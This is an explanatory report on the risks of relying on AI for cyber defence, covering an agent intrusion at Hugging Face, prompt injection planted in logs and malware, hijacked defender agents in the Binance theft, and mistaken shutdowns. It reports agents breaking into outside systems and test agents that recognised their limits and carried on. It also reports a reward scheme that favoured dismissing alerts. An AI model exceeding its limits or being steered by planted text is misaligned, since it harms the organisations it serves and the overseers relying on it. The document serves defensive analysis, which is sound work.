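### Would AI have found Hugging Face's mistakes?

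OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face through two flaws in how its software handled datasets. An AI search of that software might well have found both flaws, since the agents did. But the agents had strong models, a lot of computation and days to look, and nobody has reported running a similar search on it before the attack.

The mistakes that let the agents spread were harder to find by reading code. The shared access tool could have been dangerous even without programming errors, because its account had full administrator rights. A reviewer would have had to check permissions and stored credentials across several systems to notice the danger. Project Glasswing's reports on open-source code can't show how a particular company has set up its accounts.

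A test agent that started on one of the dataset machines would have had a good chance of finding this route. The July agents were looking for the same kind of route, and they read the tool's credential less than eight hours after running their first command there. But hundreds of them were working at once, so a single test agent might have taken much longer or missed it.

Hugging Face would also have needed to start its test in the right place. A test from the public internet might have found the dataset flaws but never reached the internal mistakes. For this reason, OpenAI plans to test software, supporting services and configuration together, and to assume that an attacker may already control one machine.

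An engineer could have found the worst mistake without AI by using an ordinary script to list every account with full administrator rights, then checking whether each one needed them. An AI agent is more useful for finding dangerous combinations, such as a harmless-looking permission that exposes a credential for another system.

Finding the mistake would not have fixed it, because Hugging Face's engineers would still have had to reduce the account's rights without locking out their colleagues. They might have put that off, since no attacker had used the mistake. In the timeline that Willison quotes, Hugging Face writes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Companies therefore cannot put off such repairs for as long, even when they already know what needs fixing.

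## What can go wrong when defence depends on AI?

A company that hands part of its defence to AI gives attackers a new target. They can mislead the AI or take it over. The AI can also shut down working systems by mistake, and the company may come to rely on a few suppliers whose models attackers use too.

### Misleading the AI through the evidence

Much of the text in a security log comes from strangers. When someone tries to log in to Larkfield Albums, the invented photo-book company, the log stores whatever they type as a username. An intruder can type a false statement there, such as a claim that Larkfield's security staff have approved the activity. A language model that later reads the log may treat the claim as true. This is a form of prompt injection, and an intruder can attempt it without any access to Larkfield's systems.

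*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested four kinds of planted text on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. False claims of authority often made it label an attack as harmless, but direct orders to ignore its instructions never did. Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, and the corrupted ones usually left out the attack or played it down.

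Planted text can also hide in malware. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a false description to malicious files that presented them as part of a security product. The description never ran and did not change what the malware did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated most of the altered files as harmless. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never rated a file as harmless, but they rated 71% and 43% of the files, respectively, as less than malicious. The researchers had chosen files that Gemini recognised as malicious, so the other two models might have rated some of them as only suspicious even without the false description.

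*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the systems of a very large technology company and had models sort the alerts. Another model played the attacker. It wrote innocent explanations into fields an intruder could control, and tried again if the sorting model did not dismiss the alert.

| Experiment | Model | Success without the defence | Success with it | Defence |
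|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang, false authority in labelling | GPT-4o mini | 68% | 15% | Warning that log fields are untrusted |
| Pandey and Bhujang, imitation of trusted text in summaries | GPT-4o mini | 96% | 27% | The same warning, plus a filter for suspicious phrases |
| Choi and colleagues, false description in malware | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 43% | Warning to distrust what a file claims about itself |
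| Canale, up to eight tries | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 56% | 30% | Fixed rule on which alerts the model may dismiss |
| Canale, up to four tries | Gemini 4 | 17% | 8% | Same |

The defences helped in every row, but none stopped the attacks completely. Adding a second defence could also make an attack more likely to succeed. When Pandey and Bhujang combined the warning with a fixed set of permitted answers, false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the warning alone.

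Warnings have limited effect because the model receives its instructions and the attacker's text in the same stream. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) argues that such defences make an attack harder without removing the weakness. It also found four kinds of defects in a widely used style of test, so exact success rates may not be reliable.

Canale's models dismissed many attacks even when nobody had planted any text. They removed about 90% of the false alarms but left staff with no alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected.

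The most promising safeguard is to decide in advance which alerts the model may dismiss. In Canale's recommended design, ordinary software scores each alert and sends the most serious ones to staff regardless of the model's assessment. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached staff this way. Gemini 4 judged the other 25 and missed none of them, while reducing false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, it missed four of 23. These numbers are small, and a real company would probably do worse because the simulated one had unusually complete logs.

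A company can also require more evidence for dismissing an alert than for passing it on. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. They report that this review substantially improved triage. If the second agent reads the same planted text, it may be misled too, so it helps more if it checks a different record. For malware, Choi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having ordinary software first check the claims in a file, for example by looking for the digital signature of the company it names.

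### Taking over the defender's AI

An agent that can read every log, cancel credentials and disconnect machines has much of the access an intruder wants. An attacker might control it through planted text or the account of an employee who uses it.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which attackers sent requests that planted misleading text in monitoring data. Agents that managed IT systems read the data and compromised their own clusters. Filtering the data according to its structure blocked these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

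In October 2026, hackers used an internal AI tool at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in an attack that stole about $6.3 billion. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, people posing as recruiters had persuaded an engineer to download malicious code in September. On 20 October the hackers used the engineer's computer to reach the AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that store and transfer cryptocurrency. Nine days later the hackers logged in to one of those computers, used credentials stolen from the other colleague, and began the theft. According to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, the FBI blames a North Korean group, while North Korea denies any role.

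News reports of Binance's account do not describe the tool as a security tool, and they omit what it normally did, which model it ran on and what permissions it had. The hackers may have given the model malicious instructions, or they may have exploited the tool's access as they would with any shared program that has too many permissions. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

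Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, calls the tool the only new element of the theft. He says of the other steps, "None of it required a model" (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The newspaper goes further than the known facts when it writes that the hackers used Binance's AI models "to carry out the attack". The tool helped them reach two computers, but they still needed stolen credentials and a permission that Segal says was too broad.

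The theft is also weak evidence about AI detection. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) reports that Binance had deployed more than 100 AI models, but used them against scams aimed at its customers. Binance says it has "expanded" its AI detection of unusual behaviour since the theft, which implies it already had some. It is unclear whether that system monitored the engineers' computers. The malware got past the security software on the first engineer's computer, and the alert that prompted Binance's investigation was about the large transfers themselves.

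The best protection against a hijacked agent is to limit what the agent can access and do. Larkfield could give its triage agent copies of the logs with the credentials removed, and no login for any other machine. To stop a program, the agent would send a request to a small piece of ordinary software that accepts only a few specific actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a cloud engineering system with similar limits on identity, rights and network access. In its evaluation, every run ended in either a verified change or a logged failure. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the system would resist a determined attacker.

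### Shutting down the wrong machine

Suppose Larkfield installs a software update on all its servers, and the update starts a program that the agent has never seen. The agent mistakes the program for an intrusion and disconnects every server. Customers can't order books until an engineer works out what happened. An attacker who learned how the agent reacts could cause the same outage by making harmless activity look like an intrusion.

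Automated security software caused outages before language models existed. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus program caused it to flag a core Windows file as a virus and quarantine it automatically. Computers in companies, hospitals and universities lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The damage was widespread because the same software acted on many machines before anyone could check whether the alarm was false.

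Slow responses are expensive too. The first transfers from Binance totalled almost $400 million, according to Greig, so about 94% of the loss came later. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) explains that transfers continued for nearly four hours because Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the hackers' authorisations. A tested procedure that started automatically might have saved a lot of money, and it wouldn't necessarily have needed AI, since a fixed limit on transfers can trigger it.

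A company can manage both risks by giving an agent permission in stages. The table shows how Larkfield might do this when the program that shrinks customers' pictures behaves strangely.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Likely cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explain the alert and recommend a response | A few minutes of an engineer's time |
| Action with approval | Prepare to stop the program and wait for an engineer to confirm | A short interruption, if the engineer agrees by mistake |
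| Reversible action | Stop the program for an hour, after which it restarts unless an engineer extends the stop | An hour without picture uploads |
| Full automation | Cancel credentials, take the server offline and rebuild it | Perhaps a day's orders |

How certain the agent needs to be before it acts depends on the cost of the break-in and the cost of the action. Suppose a break-in would cost Larkfield $50,000, and only immediate action would prevent it. Stopping the picture program for an hour costs $200. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, stopping the program is worthwhile when *p* × 50,000 is more than (1 − *p*) × 200, that is, when *p* is above 0.4%. Taking the whole site offline before Christmas might cost $20,000, so the agent would need to be at least 29% sure. If 8% of its alarms are real, it should stop the program by itself but ask a person before closing the site.

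Defenders should test an agent separately for each permission they give it, and showing that its mistakes are rare takes many checks. *SherAgent* (2026) describes an investigation agent in use at a security centre. People checked ten of its cases a day, 980 in all, and found that it had succeeded in more than 96% of them. Those cases were about 2% of its alerts, so it handled roughly 500 a day. A 4% failure rate would mean 20 failed investigations a day. That may be acceptable for an agent that gives advice, but not for one that disconnects servers. Even if all 980 cases had been correct, they would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 0.3%, which still allows one or two failures a day.

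### Sharing the attacker's blind spots

If the attacker and the defender use the same model, the defender may miss actions that the attacker's agent also classifies as harmless. The attacker can also test tricks on the model beforehand and keep only the ones that work.

A second copy of the same model adds little protection, because it tends to make the same mistakes. A different model can help more. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, if a company had accepted a file only when Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of the other two models both called it harmless, none of the 35 malicious files would have got through. But the experiment doesn't show how many harmless files this policy would hold up.

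Training can also make a model worse at catching new kinds of attacks. Canale trained a small open-weight model to sort alerts, first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly dismissed 36% of alerts from types of attack it had not seen in training. Afterwards, it wrongly dismissed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs.

The scoring may explain this. The model gained one point for dismissing a false alarm and lost one for dismissing an attack. Sending an alert to staff earned half a point if the attack was real and nothing if it was not. If an alert had probability *p* of being real, dismissing it earned (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, on average, and sending it to staff earned 0.5*p*. Dismissing the alert scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. A security team would want to see an alert with a 35% chance of being an attack,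 but this scoring rewarded the model more, on average, for dismissing it. Canale presents this explanation as a hypothesis that the experiments could not test directly.

Unfamiliar attacks are a problem for ordinary tools as well. In Canale's simulation, hand-tuned detection rules found 85% of the attacks that existed when the rules were written, but only 22% of types added later. The recommended design found 17% of the new types. Its last stage used a strong model, Gemini 4, but that model could not catch attacks that the earlier stages had not passed on.

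A defending agent may also exceed its limits. An agent that continuously attacks its owner's systems to find weaknesses has much the same task as the test agents that attacked outsiders, and many of those recognised the limits and carried on. Written instructions may not be enough, so the owner should enforce the limits with network controls and narrow credentials. A second AI can check risky actions before they run, but it should preferably come from another developer. METR's AI analysts, which ran on one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, sometimes accepted the attackers' excuses.

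### Buying protection from the makers of the threat

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI recommended using more AI for defence, and it sells AI. Anthropic publishes reports on attackers who use Claude, and offers Claude to defenders. Both companies profit if customers believe that only advanced AI can stop advanced AI. They also have less reason to promote a cheap remedy, such as removing unnecessary administrator rights, than one that uses their models.

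Their advice may still be right despite this interest. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which doesn't sell models, also expects AI to become critical to defence, though it puts ordinary security measures first.

The suppliers' best reply is that they know their models better than anyone else. They can see what attackers ask those models to do, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, and they can study new models before attackers can use them. That is a good reason to get warnings and early access from these companies, but not to let them be the only judges of how well their products work.

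Relying on a supplier is risky even when the supplier is honest. A fault in one widely used product can affect thousands of customers at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. AI suppliers can also withdraw access, as Anthropic had to under the June export controls, or refuse requests, as Hugging Face's responders found.

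A smaller model can serve as a reserve for some jobs. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with the small open-weight model, trained for longer on labelled examples, the system still missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on the model's judgement, though it passed along 10.2 false alarms a day instead of 5.8. But a version with half as much of that training missed 15 of the 25, so a company has to test its reserve model before needing it.

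### When the dangers are tolerable

The danger from planted text is tolerable if staff still see serious alerts that the model dismisses. The company should also have people check a random sample of the alerts that the model closes. A small company with nobody to read its alerts can accept a less reliable model, because even one that misses a third of attacks is better than leaving the alerts unread. It should still keep any simple rules that already page someone.

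A company can judge the danger of a hijacked agent by assuming that an intruder already controls it and listing everything the intruder could do. Larkfield could tolerate an intruder stopping the picture program for an hour, but not reading the customer database.

Automatic shutdowns are acceptable if they do little harm compared with the break-in they might prevent, and if they end by themselves. The company should also limit how many machines an agent can disconnect at once. Otherwise a single mistake can take the whole site offline, even if each shutdown is reversible.

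A company can accept a defending model's blind spots if a different kind of check covers the most important systems. That check could be another developer's model or an ordinary detection rule, as long as the company has tested it on attacks that neither its staff nor the model had prepared for. An agent that attacks its owner's systems needs a network that physically prevents it from reaching anyone else's systems.

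A company can reasonably rely on one AI supplier if it can do without that supplier for a few days. To do that, it needs its own copies of its logs and detection rules, and a replacement model that its staff have already used in an exercise. Few small companies will manage this, but they should at least make sure that their backups and their ability to cancel credentials don't depend on the supplier.
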